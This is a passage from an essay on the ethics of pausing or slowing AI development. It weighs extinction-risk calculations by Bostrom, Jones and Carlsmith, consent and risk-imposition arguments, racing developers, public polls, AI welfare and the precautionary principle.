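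People who expect AI to do alignment research doubt that safety needs much calendar time. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may themselves be misaligned. Carlsmith is much more hopeful about automated research, but he points out that even fast researchers need some time. In that case, automation would shorten a pause but not make it unnecessary.

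Gradualists deny that each level of capability brings problems that weaker systems could not have revealed. They expect next year's model to be much like this year's, so developers can find faults while they are still small. The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* raises a related complaint about timing. It agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but says Yudkowsky and Soares should have properly defended other assumptions, including that any plan worth carrying out is worth carrying out now.

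Bostrom could accept every step of this argument and still reject a long halt, because people die during the delay and he expects safety research to be most productive once the dangerous system exists. Someone worried about foreign rivals could also accept the steps but object that a country that stops alone leaves another country to make the fatal error.

Carlsmith thinks opponents of slowing down often avoid the central point. He argues that if they admit humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, and still reject slowing down, they accept that humanity will not survive those scenarios. This is a good argument against anyone who refuses even to prepare for a slowdown. As he acknowledges, it is weaker against someone who thinks a halt would create its own dangers.

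Many people also dismiss a halt as unrealistic. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) replied that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, including nuclear energy, human cloning and genetically modified food. One of her examples is a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her examples do show that restraint is common, but they are also the kind of restraint that Andreessen complains about.

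### Counting future people

Bostrom once made the best-known argument for patience. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by a single percentage point. If humanity could settle other galaxies, every second of waiting wastes energy that could have supported a vast number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Even a delay of 10 million years out of a billion would lose only 1% of the future, while extinction would wipe out all of it.

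He restates the general result in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The two papers reach such different conclusions because they count different people.

The 10-million-year figure depends on the delay being safe, the future being good, and a person who never comes to exist counting as much as one alive now. Even some people who want a halt are wary of this kind of arithmetic. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Häggström, who finds the present rush abhorrent, wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking that claim literally. The claim could justify almost any sacrifice of living people for a tiny reduction in risk.

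### How much risk is wealth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for wealth. An economics journal published his article in 2024. In the simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, and afterwards keeps the standard of living it has reached. Another year is worthwhile as long as

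v(c) < g/δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v(c) is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. Since g/δ is 10, it pays to start. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises. Society should stop when it reaches 10.

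How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and society should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% total risk of extinction. When γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2%.

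If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and society should never start running the AI for any of these values of γ. Jones made up both risks as illustrations, and nobody knows enough to tell which is nearer the truth. So when γ is 1, we can't use the model to decide whether to run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

In a second model, all the risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting for each benefit AI might bring if it goes well.

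| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth is worth only a 7% risk. By Jones's numbers, an average American already has a wellbeing of 6 on a scale that ends at 7, and ordinary economic growth would provide about half of the remaining gain. The benefit of longer lives is not limited in this way. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people should accept a risk of more than 25% for that. This supports Bostrom's view that the case for haste depends much more on medical progress than on wealth.

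Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI provides. With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth but no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as people stop discounting the future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.

The model behind that 91% compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so the figure does not necessarily contradict *Astronomical Waste*. If a safer launch fifty years later brought the same medicine, later generations would still live longer, and the main losers would be the people who died in the meantime. Jones himself says that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many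 people think extinction is worse, and should accept less risk than the table shows.

### How fast safety has to improve

Carlsmith offers a simpler test, which doesn't require guessing how many people the future might hold. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers. Then the reduction in AI risk needed to justify another year of delay ranges from 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares only about civilisation's survival, to 1 percentage point, for someone who cares only about people alive today.

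The actual break-even point is slightly lower, because a person who dies during the delay loses only the chance that the launch would have gone well. When the risk from AI is 50%, that halves the loss, so the break-even points are a little under 0.4 percentage points a year for living people and 0.05 for civilisation. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk this fast for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

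His death rate also makes a large difference to Bostrom's waiting rule, which used 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Take a starting risk of 50% and k = 0.1. With 0.75% in place of 2.5%, the risk at which people should stop waiting falls from about 19% to

P = (0.0075 − 0.0007)/(0.1 + 0.0075) ≈ 6.3%,

and the best delay grows from about 9.5 years to 10 × ln(0.5/0.063), or about 21 years.

Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's rate of 2.5% is much too high, though he says he hasn't fully traced why it differs from 0.75%. The rates differ because the world's population is fairly young. The 0.75% is the share of people who die this year, while Bostrom's 2.5% comes from the 40 years that the average living person has left. Neither rate could stay constant, since 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the true number, and 0.75% would mean that people live another 133 years on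 average.

The actual death rate among people now alive starts near 0.75% and rises as they age. The rule uses the rate at the time of launch, so the best delay in this example is between 9.5 and 21 years. If the rate had risen to 1.1% by then, for instance, the best delay would be about 17 years.

Someone who cares only about civilisation's survival can use the same rule with a yearly risk of 0.1% before the launch and none after it. The best delay is then 39 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen to 1%. The two views diverge most when safety research is slow. With k = 0.01, launching immediately is best in Bostrom's calculation for living people, while the calculation for civilisation gives a wait of about 170 years. The 39-year and 170-year waits both assume that research keeps reducing the risk at a steady rate for decades.

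Carlsmith concludes that a well-coordinated world would slow down for at least several years. His biggest doubt is that other dangers may grow in the meantime. If those dangers came to 1% a year, the 39-year wait would shrink to 17. Binder made a similar calculation for humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

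### How safe is safe enough

Many advocates of a halt would not accept a risk of a few percent. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Carlsmith wants AI companies to make a case for safety at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants and airliners. But he objects when advocates talk as though a halt would be worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less, no matter how slowly safety was improving. He also objects when they would lift a halt only after a formal proof of safety or near-complete agreement among experts.

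His reason is that civilisation faces other existential risks while it waits. Suppose the risk from AI has fallen to 1% and k is still 0.1. Reducing that risk to 0.1% would take another 23 years. If the other risks total 0.1% a year, civilisation would run a risk of about 2.3% over that time to remove 0.9 percentage points of risk from AI.

Advocates can reply that nobody knows how to measure a 1% risk. If developers tend to be optimistic, a system they rate at 1% might carry a risk of 10%, and a very demanding standard protects against that error. This is a good reason to distrust developers' estimates and require a wide margin of safety, but it doesn't justify a standard that ignores how quickly research is reducing the risk. Once research stops making a launch safer, further delay only prolongs exposure to other risks.

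## The case for limits that hold whatever the expected benefit

In the calculations of Bostrom, Jones and Carlsmith, a risk is acceptable once the expected benefit is large enough. Medicine is stricter, because a surgeon needs a patient's consent even when he is sure that an operation would lengthen her life. If he operates without it, he wrongs her even if she recovers. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery, but a launch would affect eight billion people, and no developer has their consent.

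Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but the developer endangers everyone on Earth instead of four people, doesn't know the probability of killing them, and hasn't asked for their consent. Häggström concludes that the developer has an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver.

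The one precedent he finds is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Before it, physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but their report still called for more work on the question. The project went ahead, and nobody outside it had a say. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that adding up harms and benefits also misses the difference between risking your own life and risking someone else's.

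### A right that would forbid driving

If people have a right that others not kill them, they may also have a right that others not endanger them. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a risk could violate such a right. If any risk does, nobody may drive a car or fly a plane over a house, because both slightly raise other people's chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes the result as a society of stalemates, in which each person can veto what the others do. Limiting the right to risks of extinction doesn't avoid this problem because, as Häggström points out, even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

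One possible solution is to set a threshold probability below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Nozick doubted that anyone could justify such a threshold, because stealing even a penny violates a right and it is unclear why small probabilities should be exempt when small thefts are not. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that without a good account of the threshold, the problem seems fatal to the right.

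Even a very low threshold for extinction risk permits a lot of expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. It also matters whether the threshold applies to each model or to all of them together. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. If every new model could carry that risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Developers would therefore have to share the 2%, and a company that used all of it would leave none for its rivals.

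A LessWrong post, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, goes further and argues that the line has to be drawn now, because people who accept such risks whenever the benefits look good will eventually go extinct. That doesn't follow if the risks shrink fast enough, since risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on never add up to more than 2%. A commenter replied that a successful launch might make civilisation safe enough that nobody has to take such a risk again.

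*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) proposes a different repair, which separates how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. When a careful driver kills someone, something unusual has happened that needs explaining, such as a brake failure. If a developer can't read a model's goals and the model turns out to have bad ones, that hardly needs explaining. On this approach, the developer may be imposing a serious risk even if the probability is low. This fits the intuition that careful driving is acceptable and reckless driving is not, but it doesn't specify how well a developer must understand a model.

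### Fair shares, compensation and institutions

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, people may expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, I may drive past your house because you may drive past mine. Ambulances may endanger pedestrians by running red lights because any pedestrian might someday need an ambulance.

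AI development now does badly on this test. A few companies impose the risk, and most people can't impose anything comparable in return. Investors will get large profits if all goes well, while a farmer in Malawi has no assurance of getting anything. A developer could improve matters by guaranteeing everyone access to the resulting medicine. But the exchange would still have to be good for each person, which depends on how large the risk is.

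Compensation works for many ordinary risks. Endörfer sees it as a compromise between banning a beneficial activity and letting its victims bear the harm. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it. Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores the idea that it is wrong to risk harm that cannot be repaired even in principle, because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing. Extinction is the clearest example. But this principle needs a threshold too, or it would forbid everyday activities such as crossing the street.

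A developer could pay people in advance instead. At Jones's value for a year of an average American's life, 40 remaining years are worth about $10 million, so compensating someone for a 1% risk of losing them would take $100,000. Paying that to every American would cost around $34 trillion, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. No company could afford it, and some people would refuse at any price.

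The remaining option is consent through institutions, as when an elected government approves a motorway without asking each citizen. Häggström thinks individual informed consent is the wrong standard for large projects, since it would have stopped most technological progress. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require well-informed voters and election campaigns centred on AI risk. He says none of this existed in 2025. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* similarly criticises companies that praise democracy while going ahead without the public's consent.

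Even a perfect American election would bind only Americans, but the risk falls on people in other countries too. A government also has duties that a vote can't remove. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a state's obligation to regulate AI on the human right to life, which the state must protect for people who voted against the risk as well as for those who voted for it.

None of these revisions supports giving every person a veto over every risk. But they explain why we accept the risks of traffic, and a substantial risk of extinction lacks most of the features that make those risks acceptable. The consent argument therefore gives a strong reason against a 5% risk of extinction and a weak one against a risk of one in a billion. For risks in between, applying the argument requires the same probability estimates as the calculations do.

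### Killing and letting die

Defenders of speed reply that people will also die if nobody builds superintelligence, and they haven't consented to that either. The usual answer is that a developer who launches a lethal system kills people, while one who holds back lets people die of diseases it didn't cause. Most people accept some moral difference between killing and letting die. For example, they think a doctor may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs.

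How much extra extinction risk saving lives could justify depends on how much worse killing is than letting die. If they are equally bad, preventing a year's deaths, at most 0.78% of the world's population, could justify up to 0.78 percentage points of extra risk, counting only deaths among people alive now. If killing is ten times as bad, preventing those deaths could justify only 0.078 points. Waiting would then be right as long as another year of safety research lowered the risk by more than 0.078 points, which it very probably would in the early years. Someone who thinks the prohibition on killing is absolute would accept no extra risk.

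A government that bans AI development lets people die and also stops others from trying to save them. But police also stop a man racing his sick wife to hospital along a crowded pavement. She has a claim to help, but not to help that endangers everyone else. We do allow ambulances to endanger people slightly, however, so this defence of a ban works only while the risk from AI remains considerable.

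In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) attack the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Everyday actions have huge unforeseeable effects. A trip to the shop delays other drivers, changes whom people meet and which children they have, and so leads to deaths that would not otherwise have happened. If doing harm is much worse than allowing it, they argue, we should try to do as little as possible, which is absurd. A defender of the distinction can try to limit it to foreseeable harms. It would still apply to AI developers, since several of their leaders have warned publicly that their products might cause human extinction.

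Mogensen and MacAskill themselves suggest accepting, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good with a focus on the long term. Such a duty wouldn't help the case for speed much, because calculations that count future generations usually favor waiting.

Many people who believe in prohibitions of this kind accept exceptions when enough is at stake. Few would insist on holding back if doing so almost guaranteed that a nuclear war or a pandemic would end civilisation. A limit that holds "whatever the expected benefit" is more plausible if it rules out trading lives for wealth, convenience or even longevity than if it rules out a desperate attempt to prevent extinction.

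### Whose life expectancy?

The launch date of superintelligence is the same for everyone, whereas a patient with heart disease can have an operation without her healthy neighbour having one. Bostrom's own results put the best date much earlier for people with few years left than for the young, so an average doesn't describe the interests of either group.

Suppose an 85-year-old woman has a year to live, and launching an AI system today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. She might reasonably accept the risk. Her 15-year-old granddaughter will probably live into the 2090s without the launch, and could wait ten years for the risk to fall. If the launch goes ahead now, the girl bears a risk against her own interests for other people's benefit.

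Contractualists, who think an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand or by how things turn out, a question that *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) discusses. Launching today is hard to justify to the granddaughter if we judge by prospects, and hard to justify to anyone if we judge by a bad outcome, because there would be no survivors whose benefits could count in its favor.

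The grandmother also has a complaint about waiting, and hers may well be larger, since she is almost certain to die and could have lived for centuries. Comparing complaints therefore doesn't settle the matter in the granddaughter's favor. The distinction between killing and letting die does favor the granddaughter, because she is asking others not to endanger her, while her grandmother is asking for a rescue that would. Someone who rejects that distinction has no obvious reason to side with the young.

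### May a careful developer join the race?

Many AI developers say that if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. To illustrate the incentives in a race between two countries, Carlsmith supposes that one would have a 50% chance of causing extinction if it reached superintelligence first, and the other a 60% chance. If two companies had the same odds, the more careful one would lower everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points by winning. But it would then be imposing the remaining 50% risk itself, which raises a moral question.

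The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice. A traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to shoot twenty prisoners. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will free the rest. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but denied that this was obvious, because it matters to Jim that he would be the killer. The prisoners beg him to accept. People facing a 60% risk would presumably also prefer a 50% risk, so the careful developer can say they would consent if asked. This is a much better defence than "someone else will do it anyway", which Häggström thinks explains the companies' behaviour but does not excuse it.

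But the captain's prisoners are already lined up against the wall, while AI companies are much less certain what their rivals would do. They are also poor judges of who is more careful. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI both grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each group may have been sincere, but they can't all have been right that the world needed them to win, and together they produced more competitors. A new developer can also add its own risk to its rival's instead of replacing it. If both developers in the example launched their systems and the two risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 80%.

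A developer that takes this defence seriously should therefore let outsiders test it. Carlsmith thinks it should be illegal to go ahead unless a neutral third party certifies that a system meets clear safety standards. A company could ask for such a rule and promise to stop if its rivals do. If it resists both, its claim to be racing only because others would be worse is hard to believe.

Even then, someone may refuse to be the person who destroys humanity, as the engineer in the earlier example did. She can refuse and still work on the problem. Carlsmith notes that a company that drops out can keep doing safety research for everyone's benefit and would be able to devote more of its resources to it. But it would fall behind the most capable systems and may lose the chance to study them.

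### What polls show about consent

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

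The answer seems fairly consistent across different wordings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. The share who said "too quickly" was still 63%, while 19% said "about the right pace" and 2% said "too slowly". So adding a "not sure" option may mostly reduce the number who say they are content with the pace, although the two surveys were also seven months apart.

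It is less clear what people mean by "too fast". In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and someone worried about work could say "too fast" without thinking about extinction. A slight majority also said AI was developing faster than they had expected, which is different from saying it is developing too fast.

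Bostrom expects the old to have more reason to hurry, yet in a poll from around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 called the pace of AI about right, compared with 18% of older people. Bostrom anticipates such a mismatch in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he notes that groups may differ in their beliefs about the risks. The question was also about AI's pace in general, and people might answer differently if offered a cure for ageing.

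These polls are good evidence that the public hasn't quietly agreed to the current pace. They can't show that people have refused a particular risk, because none of the questions about pace included a probability of extinction or described the downsides of a delay. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population. And if opinion reversed, so that 64% favored speed, the other 36% still wouldn't have consented.

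### Limits for the sake of AI systems

An AI system cannot consent to being created. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He feared that developers might create suffering without recognising it and then copy it on an enormous scale. This concern would apply even if AI posed no danger to people.

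Experts disagree sharply about whether to worry about AI welfare. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, one respondent was more than 99.999% sure that the risk "is nothing", while another ranked the neglect of AI welfare among the most concerning risks and feared "a profound moral catastrophe".

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) explains why uncertainty about whether an AI system deserves rights is a problem. People may wrong the system terribly if they deny it rights it deserves, or sacrifice human interests for nothing if they grant it rights it doesn't. Deleting a system that has a 15% chance of being a person might be like exposing a human to a 15% risk of death, perhaps to save $10 a month. Even safety tests could violate the system's rights if they confine it or deceive it about its situation.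 The simplest way to avoid the dilemma is not to build systems whose personhood is debatable.

Counting AI minds in a sum of wellbeing can also favor creating more of them. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that if AI systems could be far happier and more numerous than people, a strict utilitarian might accept human extinction to create them. The commentary argues that a small group has no right to gamble humanity's future on this theory. Its evidence about this group is weaker, since it relies heavily on members' social and professional ties and concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. Metzinger's moratorium doesn't raise this conflict, because it would prevent suffering by reducing the number of AI minds created.

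Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and in 2025 it gave some of them the ability to end abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious. He also wants developers to avoid building systems that merely seem conscious, because people would start to campaign for the systems' rights. Anthropic's precautions impose little burden and leave it free to keep training more capable models, while Metzinger's proposal could stop a great deal of research. It is hard to say how much, because capability and consciousness may not increase together, and regulators have no reliable test for consciousness to help them decide which training runs to forbid.

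## Whether restraint is good in itself

The arguments for restraint so far have all appealed to something it would prevent, such as extinction, a risk nobody agreed to, or suffering in artificial minds. Some writers think restraint also has value apart from what it prevents, but they often do not distinguish between four claims.

A man who never drinks might think abstinence is good for its own sake, or that moderation is part of a good character. Or he may have found that deciding glass by glass ends badly and that he does better with a fixed rule. His sister, who enjoys wine, may care only that she could stop if her doctor told her to.

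People make all four claims about AI, each in reply to a different opponent. They call restraint good for its own sake in reply to someone who asks why anyone would refuse a safe technology. They call it a virtue in reply to someone who looks only at results and ignores the motives and habits behind them. They defend a standing commitment against a developer who promises to judge every new model on its merits, and the ability to stop against someone who doubts that stopping will ever be necessary.

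### Building the brakes

Carlsmith calls developing the ability to stop "building the brakes". He wants people to be able to choose restraint in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Bill Joy (2000), a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had complained in Wired that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next generation of AI will carry a 50% risk of extinction, and that otherwise the risk is 1%. If nobody can stop the launch, the total risk is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%. If people can stop it, and in the bad case they wait until research has cut the risk to 5%, the total is 1.4%. The ability to stop lowers the total risk by 4.5 percentage points, even though there is a 90% chance that nobody will use it.

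This assumes perfect tests and leaders who act on them. More generally, the brakes are worth

p·d·w·(r₁ − r₂) − c,

where p is the chance that the system is dangerous, d is the chance that tests detect this, w is the chance that the people in charge then stop, and r₁ − r₂ is how much stopping reduces the risk. The last term, c, is the cost of having brakes at all, including the chance that somebody abuses them. If tests catch half of the dangerous systems and leaders act on half of the warnings, the 4.5 points shrink to about 1.1. A monitoring system that added more than 1.1 points to the risk of a permanent world dictatorship would then be a bad bargain for anyone who thinks such a dictatorship as bad as extinction.

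The ability to slow or stop AI development is valuable because nobody knows in advance whether it will be needed. If people were certain never to use it, it would be worth very little. Someone who wants AI to advance quickly can accept this, since rapid progress is safer when it can be stopped. This is a reason to slow down now only if dangerous systems might arrive before that ability is in place.

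### A standing commitment

Joy wanted more than the ability to stop. He called for "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was thinking of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might one day copy themselves out of control. Many countries had already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, and he hoped they could build this into "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies".

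A habit of restraint may work better than case-by-case judgment because projects become harder to stop as they progress. Joy's example is the atomic bomb, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues set out to build because they feared that Hitler would get one. Shortly after Germany surrendered in 1945, some of the physicists felt that they should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the new United Nations should know about atomic weapons. Joy thinks the project more likely continued because the first test was nearly ready.

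The philosopher Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, described how technological changes build on one another. Most look innocent at first because they are small, but each one alters the situation in which people decide about the next, so past experience becomes a poor guide. People may approve every step separately without ever deciding where the steps should lead.

Developers' estimates may also be biased. Suppose a new model's benefits justify a risk of up to 1%, but its developer typically estimates risks at a fifth of their true size. If the developer judges each model on its merits, it will approve models with true risks of up to 5%. A fixed rule against launching anything with an estimated risk above 0.2% would correct the error. But if the developer's estimates were accurate, the same rule would block many models worth launching. The case for a strict rule therefore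 depends on the size and direction of the bias.

In 2000, Joy thought scientists would quite likely make the breakthrough needed for "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, within 20 years. More than 26 years later, nobody has built the general-purpose assemblers he feared. If governments had renounced molecular nanotechnology then, they would have restricted a wide field of research to prevent a danger that still hasn't arrived. Carlsmith's rule is more flexible than renunciation because it sets a new standard for each level of capability. He would also reconsider the standards if, for example, unapproved projects were catching up.

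### The precautionary principle

Jonas proposed a more general commitment in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He wanted people to give priority to forecasts of catastrophe when forecasts conflict. According to *technology philosophy and faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, he thought nobody may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". He also thought it unjust to mock alarmists when a disaster doesn't happen, because they give their warnings to prevent it.

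Hans Jonas's position goes beyond the precautionary principle in environmental law, which lets governments act against a serious threat before the science is certain. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Guillaume, 2019) explains that governments treat such measures as provisional and adjust them as they learn more. Jonas thought that the uncertainty would never go away and that the mere possibility of the worst outcome was enough reason to act.

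The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that broad versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. They seem to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Applied to AI, a broad version would forbid launching superintelligence because it might kill everyone, and would also forbid delaying it because people it could have saved might die.

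Jonas's rule has the same weakness, since there may be a forecast of catastrophe on each side of a choice. He warned that raising the whole world to the living standards of rich countries would exhaust fossil fuels and disrupt the climate. He was right to worry about the climate, but more than a billion people have escaped extreme poverty since 1990, and acting only on his warning might have kept many of them poor.

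Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also count the downsides of precaution. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed a version of this principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He drew on John Rawls's discussion of when it is reasonable to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For Gardiner, following the rule is reasonable under three main conditions: there are no reliable probabilities, people have little to gain beyond a minimum they can secure by being cautious, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

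Advanced AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the danger, and informed people's estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. But tests of actual systems could narrow that range, in which case the principle would no longer apply.

The condition about gains is much less secure. Extra wealth may add little for a comfortable American, as Jones's model suggests when γ is 2, but extra decades of healthy life would add a lot. An 85-year-old with a year to live has no acceptable minimum to protect. The condition fits a short delay better than a permanent ban because most people would still receive the benefits later, though it doesn't fit those who would die in the meantime.

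Maximin compares the worst outcome of every option. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also end civilisation during a halt. If extinction is possible either way, maximin doesn't favour either option, and people have to ask which one makes extinction more likely, which requires comparing the probabilities they supposedly lacked.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which keeps the principle from applying to every imaginable disaster. People who regard AI takeover as science fiction will say that the threat fails this test, though many AI researchers disagree. The principle gives reasonable support to a delay of a few years when people would mainly give up faster economic growth, but much weaker support to a ban that would result in many deaths.

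### Restraint as a virtue

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) that nobody can foresee the effects of new technologies well enough to rely on fixed rules or calculations alone. She thinks people also need good character, and describes twelve virtues for a technological age, including self-control, humility, courage and care.

A person with these virtues won't always choose less technology, since courage and care can be reasons to try a risky treatment. Joy's grandmother, a nurse, thought people shouldn't take antibiotics unless they really needed them. He admires the common sense that led her to this view before there was scientific evidence for it. But she didn't oppose progress, and Joy's diabetic grandfather benefited greatly from better treatments.

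Aristotle thought of a virtue as a mean between two faults and advised people to lean away from the fault they are more prone to. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that Jonas alludes to this advice at the end of his book. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake and rivals a few months behind is probably more prone to haste. A drug regulator may be more prone to delay, because the public blames it for approving a harmful drug and seldom notices the people who died waiting for a good one. Humility could therefore lead the company to slow down and the regulator to speed up.

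Jonas thought people must also learn to feel the right kind of fear. A parent fears for her child without trying, but nobody naturally fears for strangers who will live centuries from now. He considered it a duty to imagine their fate vividly enough to be moved by it. Ferguson notes that Jonas called fear only a useful "first word" in the search for what is good. Fear can make people pay attention to a danger, but they still have to work out how large the danger is and whether holding back would reduce it.

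### Human limits

The political philosopher Michael Sandel comes closer to valuing restraint for its own sake. In *The Case against Perfection* (2004), he objected to parents using genetic engineering to give their children greater talents. He thought the deeper problem was the drive to master what we should accept as a gift, and he praised an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he took from the theologian William May. He thought that neither people's rights nor a count of costs and benefits fully captured what was wrong with this drive.

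The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a new model is not a child and Sandel did not object to medicine that heals. An AI system that cured cancer would seem acceptable by his standard, but one that let people redesign human nature would not.

Jonas had similar worries about what technology would do to human life even if it worked. If people abolished death, he argued, they would have to stop having children, and there would no longer be anyone seeing the world for the first time. He also rejected the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch's hope that machines would remove all drudgery and turn work into a hobby. He thought people in such a world would know that what they did "does not really matter" and that they could just as well not do it. He also thought that controlling people's behavior with drugs or electrodes took away some of their dignity, even if they consented and there were no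 side effects.

Jonas wondered whether any ethics could control modern technology without a sense of the sacred, but he didn't think philosophers could rely on religion. He tried instead to show that a duty to preserve humanity follows from the nature of life. Guillaume finds that Jonas never really established this. In 1972 Jonas admitted that he got stuck here, and he fell back on humility. He wrote that when people can't foresee or judge the effects of their power, restraint is "second best to the possession of wisdom itself".

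Religious writers can appeal to the sacred directly. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence, which warns that putting a human artifact in God's place is idolatry. In his message for World Communications Day 2026, Pope Leo XIV urged people not to surrender their thinking and imagination to machines. Neither text rejects AI, and the Vatican's note describes technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God in creation. Both are mainly about how people should use and regard AI, and say much less about how capable it may become.

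If restraint were good in itself, we would have a reason to hold back permanently, even after the technology became safe. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. Permanent limits would also need permanent enforcement, which he expects to be hard to sustain and perhaps dangerous.

### The reversal test

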